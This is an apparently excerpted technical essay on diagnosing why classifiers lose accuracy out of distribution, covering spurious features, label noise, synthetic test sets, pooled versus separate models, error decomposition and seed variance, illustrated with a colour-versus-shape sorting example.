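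In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the usual situation. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes such a condition in words: the link between the non-causal features and the label must either reverse in the OOD data or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

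A link that weakens can become harmful long before it reverses. In the example, relying on colour becomes a mistake once colour agrees with the label in fewer than 70% of the photographs, but the link reverses only when agreement falls below half. The 70% threshold depends on how well a model could do without colour, so nobody can find it by measuring the shift alone.

When Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited the leading benchmarks, most still showed accuracy on the line. They therefore consider most of these benchmarks misspecified for testing robustness to spurious features, though the benchmarks may still be good tests of other things, such as performance on an unfamiliar drawing style. The image datasets in the audit came from DomainBed and WILDS, which includes Camelyon17, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*.

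A few datasets did qualify. Colored MNIST meets the condition by design, because its test environment reverses the link between colour and label. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for more datasets where an event such as a pandemic has disrupted the usual correlations. Suppose a hospital normally uses its portable X-ray machine only for the sickest patients. A model could learn to associate that machine's images with disease. If the hospital then started using the machine for everyone during a pandemic, the association would weaken, and the new X-rays could be used to test whether the model relied on it.

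The shared-reliance example above suggests some caution about the audit. Colour was no better than chance in the OOD data, and using it lowered every model's accuracy there, but the line still rose because all the models used colour equally. A rising line can show that a benchmark contains no harmful shift only if the models differ in how much they rely on the feature.

A benchmark can be poor even if models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower out-of-distribution accuracy on it. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that benchmarks built to test spurious correlations often disagree, and the best methods on one do badly on another. They concluded that some of these benchmarks don't measure a method's performance meaningfully, and advised developers to choose methods using the benchmark most similar to their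 own problem.

### Choosing images that reverse the line

Across models, OOD accuracy can rise with in-distribution accuracy on a whole test set but fall on part of it. Suppose a model that classifies by colour has higher in-distribution accuracy than one that classifies by shape. Half the OOD photographs were taken indoors, where colour agrees with the label 95% of the time, and half outdoors, where it agrees 55% of the time. If the shape model is 70% accurate in both settings, the colour model is more accurate overall, at 75%, but 15 points less accurate outdoors.

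Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such subsets without using information about where or how the images were taken. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models of many architectures per dataset and recorded which models classified each OOD example correctly. Their method, OODSelect, gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimize the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples, with a penalty that keeps the subset close to a chosen size.

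For each dataset, the table shows the largest reported subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| OOD test set | Correlation, all examples | Size of subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
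| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (photographs from a new dataset) | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Only the chest X-ray subset contains more than half of its test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions, but the rank correlations in the PACS and hospital 5 subsets are positive. A few unusual models probably produce the negative correlations in those two subsets. The results for chest X-rays and CivilComments are much stronger.

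Because OODSelect searches for a falling line, it could produce one by chance. Among thousands of images, some will happen to be ones that the weaker models got right and the stronger ones got wrong. To guard against this, the researchers used 60% of the models to select the images, 20% to choose settings and the remaining 20% to calculate the correlations in the table. A coincidence among the first group of models would not reappear in the last group. Some selections failed this check. For instance, a subset of 50 Terra Incognita images had a positive correlation of 0.40 on the held-out models.

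In other checks, random subsets still showed the rising line in most cases, as did subsets of the images least like the ID data, as measured by CLIP. Putting entire families of architectures, such as ResNets, on one side of the split changed the strength of the correlation for chest X-rays, but it stayed negative. The selected subsets also overlapped across sizes more than random ones would, but this is less informative because every selection used the same models.

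The held-out models show that the pattern is not a coincidence among particular models, but they don't show that a shift caused it, because selecting certain ID photographs can produce the same pattern. In the running example, if the subset contains only ID photographs in which colour disagrees with the label, every colour reader, held out or not, gets all of them wrong, while the shape reader gets 70% right. The line still slopes down when photographs in which colour agrees are added, as long as they make up less than 70% of the subset. Since colour agrees in 90% of ID photographs, such a subset can include up to a third of the ID test set.

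In the OOD data where the colour reader is more accurate overall, colour agrees with the label 75% of the time, and the same arithmetic allows a subset of up to 83% of the examples. A very large subset can therefore show a falling line even when relying on colour works better on the whole test set. Running OODSelect on ID data too would help show how much larger the OOD subsets are.

A subset's size can also mislead. An image that every model classifies correctly adds the same amount to every model's score, so it makes the subset larger without changing the direction of the line. The 55,000 chest X-rays in the table could include a few thousand on which better models do worse and tens of thousands on which the models hardly differ, so the result does not mean that better models are worse for 77% of patients.

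Incorrect labels could also produce a falling line. With two possible labels, a model that finds the true label 90% of the time scores 10% on mislabelled images, while one that finds it 70% of the time scores 30%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue against this explanation because the correlation is usually near zero on the images that models misclassify most often. But on the smallest sets of these images it is exactly zero, probably because every model got every image wrong, so accuracy did not vary. And on the 7,500 most often misclassified chest X-rays, the correlation is −0.44.

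Vision-language models that were not trained on the ID data for these tasks provide better evidence against labelling errors. Among these models, those with higher ID accuracy also tended to have higher accuracy on the OODSelect images, with correlations of at least 0.62 on every image dataset and 0.94 on chest X-rays. If the selected images were mostly mislabelled, the better vision-language models should have done worse on them too. This suggests that the negative correlation among the other models depends on what they learned from the ID training data, as it would if they relied on a spurious feature. However, a model that gives nearly the same answer for every X-ray would score about the same on both sets, so the 0.94 correlation may reflect guessing. The researchers also warn against treating these results as proof of robustness, because both sets may be OOD for these models, or both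 may have been in their training data.

The selected images' common features are harder to identify. In Terra Incognita, the excluded images tend to show centred animals in daylight, while the selected ones include partly hidden animals and infrared photographs. This difference could reflect a shortcut, or rare or unseen factor values. For chest X-rays, the selected subset has more pleural conditions than the full set (68% against 61%) and about the same share of X-rays without findings (39% against 38%). The subset's two figures add up to more than 100%, so the pleural figures probably cover only X-rays whose reports mention such conditions.

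A stronger test would hold out images as well as models. A researcher could use half the OOD images to find a description, such as "infrared photographs", and then check whether the line also slopes downward for images in the other half that match the description. OODSelect's subsets are lists of particular images, so they can't be used to predict results on new images unless someone can describe what the listed images have in common. The researchers tried to generate descriptions automatically, but the results were inconsistent. In the preprint, they wrote that accuracy on the line "is often" an artefact of combining different examples. They changed this to "can be" in the published version, and that wording fits the evidence better.

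### Falling lines from label noise

Even when models with higher in-distribution accuracy really do have lower accuracy on a whole out-of-distribution test set, this doesn't prove that they use a shortcut. Sanyal and colleagues produced this pattern in a simulation in which no feature had a spurious link to the label. Each example had one feature that carried information about the label and 299 nuisance features of pure noise. The researchers flipped 20% of the training labels and fitted linear classifiers to training sets of different sizes.

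The informative feature doesn't predict the flipped labels, so a classifier can fit them only by giving weight to nuisance features that happen to single out those examples. These weights do limited harm to ID accuracy because the nuisance features vary around zero and their effects partly cancel. A larger training set raises ID accuracy by helping the classifier learn the informative feature, but it also contains more flipped labels to memorise, so the classifier uses more nuisance features.

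In the OOD data, every nuisance feature shifts by an average of 0.25 in the direction that lowers the classifier's score. Suppose a positive example has a score of 1, and the classifier gives each nuisance feature it uses a weight of 0.05 or −0.05 (invented values). Each of these features then lowers the score by 0.0125. With 40 of them, the score falls to 0.5 and the example is still classified correctly, but with 100 it falls to −0.25 and the example is misclassified. The scores of negative examples also fall, so a large enough shift makes the classifier label everything negative. Larger training sets therefore gave higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. Without the flipped labels, both accuracies rose together.

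Sanyal and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the chance that the shift turns a positive answer negative. Let k be the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, τ and M the smallest and largest sizes of their weights, γ the average movement against those weights, C the highest score of any example and σ a measure of how much the movement varies. If C is at most kτγ, the chance is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

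Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

With the numbers above, the condition first holds at k = 80, where Γ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. At k = 100, with the simulation's variance of 0.001, Γ is 125 and an error is practically certain. The theorem applies to one classifier at a time, so a falling line also requires ID accuracy to rise with k, as it did in the simulation.

In the simulation, Sanyal and colleagues shifted the data against each classifier's own weights, so every classifier faced a different shift, whereas in an ordinary plot all models face the same test set. As they rotated the shift away from this worst direction, the line gradually changed from falling to rising. With 299 nuisance features, a random direction would typically be almost perpendicular to the weights, and so nearly harmless. A single shift could still hurt many models at once if they had memorised the same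 wrong labels and therefore had similar weights.

Sanyal and colleagues trained over 400 networks to recognise the type of site, such as a wind farm, in real satellite images. In 90% of the training images, they artificially matched the type of site to a particular region of the world, which served as the spurious feature. They also applied label noise with a probability of 0.5, and tested the networks on later images without the artificial link to region.

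| Training data | Did the networks fit every training label? | Line |
|---|---|---|
| Link to region, correct labels | Yes | Rises |
| Link to region, noisy labels | No | Rises, but less clearly |
| Link to region, noisy labels | Yes | Falls |
| No added link to region, noisy labels | Yes | Almost no correlation |

On these images, label noise without the link to region removed the rising line but didn't reverse it, so the evidence that noise alone can reverse a line comes from the simulation, which used a specially chosen shift. For real images, the experiments suggest that a falling line may reflect a shortcut combined with memorised errors. If so, correcting the labels could help even if the shortcut remained in the data.

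The first row of the table is relevant to the opposite inference. The researchers deliberately added a strong spurious link to the training data and left it out of the test data, and the line still rose. Perhaps the networks made little use of region, or perhaps they all used it to a similar extent. The plot can't distinguish these possibilities, but changing the apparent region of an image while keeping the site the same would help.

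## Reading results that disagree between test sets

A plot of many models or a set of altered images often leaves several causes possible, but a developer can narrow them down by comparing scores on several test sets. Suppose the developer of the shape classifier in the running example adds two synthetic test sets, both labelled by shape. One shows objects in bright light with colours reassigned at random. The other shows them in dim light, with colour matching shape as often as it did in training.

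| Cause of the drop | ID data | Random colours, bright light | Usual colours, dim light | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier uses colour | 90% | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| Classifier is weak in dim light | 90% | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Invisible order reverses some labels | 90% | 90% | 90% | 75% |

As with the altered copies, each visible cause lowers only the matching synthetic score, and the invisible order lowers neither. The colour reader scores 50% here instead of 10% because random colours don't predict the label, whereas swapped colours usually predicted the wrong one.

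The table shows the pattern of scores that each cause produces. A developer has to infer the cause from the scores, and each pattern can also have other causes.

### Good synthetic scores, bad real scores

The last row also fits a classifier that uses shape in bright light and colour in dim light. It scores 90% on both synthetic sets because each set changes only one factor. If half the real photographs are dim, and colour matches shape in 60% of those, it scores 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75% on real data. A third synthetic set, with random colours in dim light, would expose the problem, since the classifier would score only 50% on it.

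The developer may also have left out the factor that matters, such as the camera's angle, or rendered a factor badly. Software that dims a photograph by scaling down its pixel values doesn't add the grain that a real camera produces in low light, so a model could pass a test on these images and still fail on real dim photographs. The developer could check this with as few as forty real photographs taken in dim light, because a model that is 90% accurate should get about 36 right and one that is 60% accurate about 24.

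Wrong labels are another possible cause. If annotators mislabelled 18.75% of the new photographs, independently of the model's errors, the scores would exactly match the last row. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) describes a chest X-ray that labelling software marked as pneumonia, although the report recorded no evidence of pneumonia. Two radiologists who reviewed a sample of labels from two large public datasets disagreed with a substantial number of them. Labelling errors cause a drop between datasets only if they are more common, or of a different kind, in the test data. That is plausible here because the public collections used different labelling software.

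The files themselves may be faulty. Suppose software at the new plant swaps the red and blue channels in 18.75% of photographs. The colour reader's accuracy then falls from 90% to 75%, although the objects are like those in training. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that the same shift in the data can come from a change in the population or a fault in the data pipeline. They reproduce both on older labelled data to estimate current performance and how much a repair would help. In their experiments with simulated faults, separating the two sources generally improved both estimates.

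### Bad synthetic scores, good real scores

Suppose the colour reader scores 50% with random colours but 90% on photographs from another new plant. The simplest explanation is that colour still matches shape in 90% of cases at that plant, so this test set can't reveal the model's reliance on colour.

*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) describes a public collection of brain scans in which the scans without tumours came from one source and those with tumours from others. A classifier that used only features from the image files' headers, and no anatomy, separated the two groups with 95.9% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group) on the official test set. In a collection of chest X-rays, a similar classifier scored 99.2% within the training data but 49.6% on the official test set, which is no better than guessing. Both collections contained a shortcut, but it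 failed only on the X-ray test set.

A model can also score low on a synthetic test because of a rendering or editing artefact, or because the test uses a factor value that never occurs in the real data. For example, a model that is weak in dim light will still do well at a plant that is always bright. The low score is still a useful warning if anyone plans to use the model elsewhere.

A model can score the same on ID and real data even when something has changed, because effects can cancel. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on circles and 85% on squares, so 90% overall when both are equally common. At a new plant, its accuracy is 3 points lower on each shape, but 80% of the objects are circles. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 82% = 90%. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) warns about this effect and restricts its analysis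 to datasets in which the mix of labels stays the same. Reporting accuracy separately for each label would reveal the drop in this example.

### Sorting the real photographs

Before training anything new, the developer can sort the real photographs by the suspected factor. If dim light is the cause, the model should be 90% accurate on the bright photographs and 60% accurate on the dim ones. If the cause is an order that reverses labels regardless of light, the model should be 75% accurate on both groups.

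Sorting by colour requires more care, because both the colour reader and a pure shape reader can score much higher on photographs in which colour agrees with the label than on those in which it disagrees. The colour reader would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. The shape reader can also show a large gap if an invisible order reverses labels. Suppose colour matches shape in 90% of the new photographs and the order reverses 18.75% of the labels. Colour then agrees with the label in 0.9 × 0.8125 + 0.1 × 0.1875 = 75% of photographs, the same as in the colour explanation. The shape reader would score 88% on those photographs and only 36% on the rest, because 67.5% of the rest have reversed labels.

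A developer could easily mistake this for reliance on colour. The developer can check this by having a person judge the shape in each photograph, then sorting the photographs by whether colour matches shape. A model that relies on shape scores 75% on both groups, while a model that relies on colour still scores 100% where they match and 0% where they don't.

*From Training to Deployment* (2026) proposes a test that requires data from at least three environments but no retraining. The test perturbs one feature at a time and measures how much the average effect on the prediction varies between environments. A feature whose effect varies may be spurious. The test works best when the causal features have the same distribution in every environment, which is unlikely for features such as age or income in different regions.

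### Training on data from the new place

With enough labelled photographs from the new plant, the developer can train a new model on some of them and test it on the rest. If the original problem was colour or dim light, the new model can reach 90%, as long as the dim photographs show the shape clearly enough. If an invisible order reverses labels at random, the new model will also score about 75%, because nothing in the photographs shows which labels are reversed.

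This test also controls for difficulty. *WILDS* (2020), which introduced a collection of datasets with real shifts, points out that comparing ID accuracy with OOD accuracy changes the test data as well as the match between training and test, and the new data may simply be harder. It therefore recommends keeping the test data fixed and changing the training data. The researchers rarely had enough data to train only on the new source, so they usually replaced part of the training set with examples from it.

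One task was to find wheat heads in photographs of fields. A model trained in Europe was 77.1% accurate on other European photographs and 51.2% accurate on photographs from other continents, a drop of 26 points. A model trained partly on half of the photographs from each new location was 63.3% accurate on the other half, compared with 49.6% for the original model on the same photographs. Training on the new locations therefore recovered only about 14 of the 26 points.

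The results varied greatly between locations, which the average for all locations does not show. In one set of US photographs, accuracy rose from 48.9% to 73.3%. In another it rose from 16.0% to only 34.7%, and the researchers blame strong contrast and wheat heads hidden under leaves. In a set from Canada, the original model had already scored 77.1%, and the new training data added only about one percentage point.

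In another case, training on the target group didn't help. The researchers used records of street stops by New York police to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of having a weapon had one. They measured precision, the share of people flagged by the model who did have a weapon, at the threshold where the model found 60% of all weapons. Precision was 36.2% for white pedestrians and 13.5% for Black pedestrians. A model trained on the same number of examples, all of them stops of Black pedestrians, had a precision of 13.1% for that group.

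The researchers conclude that a shift between groups did not cause the disparity. They suggest that the data are noisier for some groups and that the model may need more features, which would be unmeasured variables in the terms used here. But precision also depends on how common weapons are, and the Black people police stopped were about five times less likely to have one. That difference is large enough to produce the gap even if the model separated armed from unarmed people equally well in both groups. A measure that doesn't depend on the base rate would be a better test of whether information is missing.

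If the new model doesn't reach 90%, the developer still can't be sure that a variable is missing. There may be too few new photographs to learn from, the labels may be wrong, or the new photographs may lack visible detail.

### When the missing variable never changes

Training a new model can also restore accuracy when a variable is missing. Suppose the new plant has no changing orders but permanently sends small round objects to the square bin and small square ones to the circle bin. Small objects make up 18.75% of the total at both plants, so the original model scores 75% at the new one. The missing variable is which plant's rule applies. That variable never changes at the new plant, so a model trained there can learn the rule from size and shape and score 90%.

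To detect this, the developer can compare a separate model for each plant with a pooled model trained on equal numbers of photographs from both. The separate models score 90% each. If the photographs don't show which plant they come from, they don't determine which rule applies to small objects, and the pooled model averages 50% on those objects. Its overall accuracy is 0.8125 × 90% + 0.1875 × 50% = 82.5%.

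| Cause of the drop | New model at the new plant | Two separate models, average over both plants | One pooled model, average over both plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier uses colour | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Classifier is weak in dim light | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Order reverses labels at random | 75% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Permanent rule for small objects | 90% | 90% | 82.5% |

Only the permanent rule makes the pooled model worse than the separate ones, though in practice a pooled model could also be worse because it is too small to learn both kinds of photograph. *WILDS* reports an attempt to predict where proteins bind to DNA, which differs between cell types even when the DNA sequence is the same. Adding a measurement specific to each cell type was not enough to train one model that worked for all cell types at once. The paper suggests that the model, the inputs or both may have been too limited.

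Pooling also provides more training data, which can hide a conflict between rules. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) trained networks on two sources together and tested them on a third. To control for the amount of data, one version of the experiment cut the pooled set to the size of the smaller single source, so any remaining advantage would have to come from the variety of the data.

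A more serious problem is that the pooled model may recognise the source. If the new plant has a green conveyor belt, the model can learn to apply the new rule whenever it sees green. It then scores 90% at both plants, and the comparison doesn't reveal that the rule changed. Sources are often easy to recognise. Rafferty and Rajan trained a classifier that identified, with near-perfect accuracy, which of four public datasets a chest X-ray came from. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) describes a simple way to check for this by keeping the network and image processing unchanged and replacing the diagnostic labels with dataset names.

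Pooling datasets can even create a new shortcut. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing* (2026) deliberately took all its malignant images from one dataset and all its negative images from another. Two networks trained on this mixture were 50% and 53% accurate on a third dataset, and they classified almost everything as malignant. Mixing the datasets within each class instead raised one network's accuracy to 85%.

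### Does the label reveal the source?

Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, proposes a more direct test for a changed rule. The developer pools equal numbers of examples from both sources and trains two classifiers to guess the source, one from the input alone and the other from the input and its label. If both sources follow the same rule, the label provides no further information about the source once the input is known. The test statistic is

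D = CE(Z | X) − CE(Z | X, Y)

where Z is the source, X the input, Y the label and CE the average log loss on held-out data. It estimates how many bits of information the label adds, up to a maximum of 1. With identical photographs at both plants and labels that follow the rules exactly, the permanent rule for small objects would give D = 0.1875, the share of objects whose label differs. Random reversals of the same share of labels would give about 0.10. A change in colour or light alone would give 0.

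A recognisable source also limits how large D can be. The information in the input and the information added by the label can't total more than 1 bit, so if photographs reveal the plant almost perfectly, D must be close to zero whatever the rules are. Oda therefore treats a low D as inconclusive in that case.

D can also be positive when the rule is the same. Suppose red squares are more common at the new plant, as in the colour explanation, and the classifier given only photographs is good at detecting colour but bad at detecting shape. The other classifier also gets the label, which indicates the shape, so it will guess the source more accurately and D will be positive. Oda proves that this overestimate can't exceed the avoidable loss of the photograph-only classifier, so the developer should put the most effort into improving that classifier before accepting a positive result.

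A model trained on one source can do badly on the other merely because the inputs are unfamiliar. In one of Oda's experiments, a score based on swapping models between sources rose from 0.001 to 0.346 as the inputs moved further apart, although the rule never changed. Of the measures compared across 202 pairs of datasets with known shifts, only D and another estimate of the same quantity perfectly separated changed rules from changed inputs. D still can't show whether a missing variable, a new labelling guideline or labelling errors changed the relation between input and label.

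### Where the error arises in the network

The tests so far treat the model as a single unit. Galstyan and colleagues divide a network into a feature extractor, which turns each image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier, which turns those numbers into a label. They keep the extractor fixed and compare four error rates:

- a, the trained network's error on data from the training environments
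- b, the lowest error on the test data that any final classifier could reach
- c, the error on the test data of a final classifier fitted to training and test data together
- d, the trained network's error on the test data

The total d is the sum of four parts. The first, training underfitting, equals a. Test-set inseparability, b − a, is large when the features don't separate the labels in the test data. Training-test misalignment, c − b, is large when the features separate the labels in each dataset but no single final classifier works for both. Classifier non-invariance, d − c, is large when a suitable final classifier exists but training didn't find it.

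The corner-contrast example from earlier shows the difference between the last two parts. Squares scored 0.8 and circles 0.2 in bright light, but 0.4 and 0.1 in dim light, both below the threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 would have worked in both conditions, so this is classifier non-invariance. If the light were dimmer still, squares might score 0.2 and circles 0.05. That would be misalignment, because dim squares would have the same score as bright circles and no threshold would work in both conditions.

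In the running example, a is 10% and d is 25%, so the other three parts add up to 15 points. The table shows where those points would appear.

| Cause | What the features contain | Part that accounts for the 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour only | Inseparability |
| Colour | Colour and shape, but the final classifier uses only colour | Non-invariance |
| Dim light | No shape information in dim photographs | Inseparability |
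| Dim light | Shape, but in a form that conflicts with bright photographs | Misalignment |
| Dim light | Shape, in a form that a different final classifier could use | Non-invariance |
| Random reversals | Shape | Inseparability |
| Permanent rule for small objects | Shape and size | Misalignment, if most of the data come from the old plant |

The parts show which component of the network to repair, but each can have several causes. Inseparability is especially ambiguous, because it can mean that the extractor discarded useful information or that the image never contained it. Retraining the whole network on the new data, as described above, can help distinguish these two cases.

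Galstyan and colleagues applied this method to two datasets. In their version of Colored MNIST, each environment assigned new colours to three digits, so the link between colour and digit was perfect in training and the test colours were unseen. For most training methods, the features separated the digits in every environment, and almost all the error came from misalignment and non-invariance. Error in the new environment was usually above 80%, worse than the 67% expected from guessing, though this may partly reflect which colours happened to appear in the one environment they analysed. One training method, which penalises features that depend on the environment, reduced the error to 9%.

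On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from five hospitals, inseparability was the largest part of the error for the models that did well. As training made features from different hospitals more alike, the features became worse at separating tumours from healthy tissue at unseen hospitals. Galstyan and colleagues therefore trained only the final classifier, using a fixed feature extractor pretrained on ImageNet without labels. Error at the test hospital fell from 28.7% to 7.7%, and to 7.0% after they changed one training setting.

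They take this as evidence that it can help to keep rich features and concentrate on the final classifier. But the fixed extractor had a different architecture and was trained on a different dataset, and either difference could explain much of the gain. The estimates of the parts of the error are also rough. At a second unseen hospital, the estimated minimum error with these features was 12.3%, yet one of the trained models had an error of 9.7%.

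### Several runs of the same training

All these tests diagnose one trained model, but the next training run might produce a model with a different fault. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that are about equally accurate on ID data. These models may behave very differently on other data.

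The running example could easily be underspecified. Suppose that in the training photographs, colour is linked to the label and dim light is missing. One training run might produce a model that relies on colour, and the next a model that relies on shape but does poorly in dim light. Both score 90% on ID data and 75% on real photographs that combine the two shifts. The developer would get the first row of the opening table from one run and the second row from the other, with the same code and data.

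D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which controls things like the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test set | ResNet-50 | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
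| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet (real photographs) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

A copy's accuracy on ImageNet was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the corrupted images. Accuracy varied much less between copies on ObjectNet, where every copy of ResNet-50 did badly. D'Amour and colleagues use this contrast to diagnose failures. If every copy fails in the same way, the training data probably favour the faulty behaviour or lack the necessary information. If the copies differ widely, the data allow better models, and which model training produces is more or less arbitrary.

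Underspecification is more severe for some datasets than for others. In the WILDS datasets, excluding two that measure accuracy on small groups, the average standard deviation between runs was 2.6 points on OOD data and 2.0 points on ID data. The WILDS paper suggests that training on several environments and using a separate OOD validation set to choose model settings may have reduced the variation.

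Newer and larger models still vary between training runs. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recognition model with a two-billion-parameter language model six times, starting from identical weights. The share of words it got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points between runs on data like the training recordings, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection. The run that did best on the familiar data did worst on Common Voice. With a language model four times as large, three runs differed by 0.06 points on the familiar data and 2.66 on Common Voice. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model differed by 7.7 points in accuracy, which invalidated five conclusions the researchers had already written down.

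A larger test set doesn't remove this uncertainty. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) adds the variance between training runs to the usual variance from a limited test set. If each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points, even with unlimited test data. By the paper's formula, a lead of less than about 2.3 points would then have more than a 5% chance of being false. Averaging five runs of each method would lower that threshold to about 1 point.

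A model that generates answers by random sampling can get a different score each time it is run on the same test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The variation was largest on tests with only 30 or 40 questions, so a 15-point drop on such a test may be due to random sampling alone.

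Comparing several runs can also help identify the cause of particular errors. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (Şimşek, Hall and Sagun, 2022) measured how much ten networks disagreed about each image in CIFAR-10 and three related OOD datasets. Most of the drop in accuracy came from images on which the networks disagreed. These images often had unusual colours or lacked clear features of the object. When the networks agreed on a wrong answer, the image often had a wrong label or a background typical of another class, such as the sea behind an aeroplane. A person can usually tell which by looking at the image. In the running example, reversed labels would also make the networks agree on the "wrong" answer, but the photograph would look normal.

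### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with tests that need no new training data and leave the expensive ones until last.

1. **Check the scores.** Look for training examples that also appear in the ID test set, calculate error bars, and repeat the evaluation if the model samples its answers. Then run some old data through the new data pipeline. This can rule out chance, an inflated ID score and many software faults.

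2. **Check the labels.** Ask experts to relabel a random sample from both test sets, using more information than the model receives. If they find no errors among 200 new labels, the true error rate is probably below 1.5%, far too low to explain a 15-point drop.

3. **Repeat the training.** Train at least five models with different seeds and score each of them on every test set. If they all show the same pattern, the cause is unlikely to be an accident of one run. If they differ, diagnose each model separately.

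4. **Change the suspected factors.** Test each factor alone and then in combination, and include images that have passed through the generator without any requested change. Good scores rule out a large effect of these factors only for changes that the generator renders realistically.

5. **Compare the effect with the drop.** Sort the real data by each factor and multiply its effect by how common it is. If the result is much smaller than the drop, that factor can't be the main cause.

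6. **Train on the new source.** Use the same number of examples as before, if possible. Full recovery rules out random label errors, invisible variables that change from case to case, and lost detail as major causes. If accuracy doesn't recover, train on increasing amounts of data to see whether it is still rising.

7. **Compare pooled and separate models.** Keep the amount of training data equal and check whether a classifier can recognise the source. If it can't, and the pooled model does as well as the separate ones, a permanent change in the rule is unlikely. If it can, try to remove the signs of the source, for example by masking the conveyor belt, and repeat the comparison.

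8. **Measure the suspected variable.** If the earlier results suggest that something is missing from the input, collect it, or a good proxy, for some cases from both sources. Then retrain with and without it. At the sorting line, this would mean recording when the order is in force. If accuracy at the new plant returns to 90% only when the model has that record, the order explains the drop. If accuracy stays at 75%, the developer can rule out the order and test another variable.
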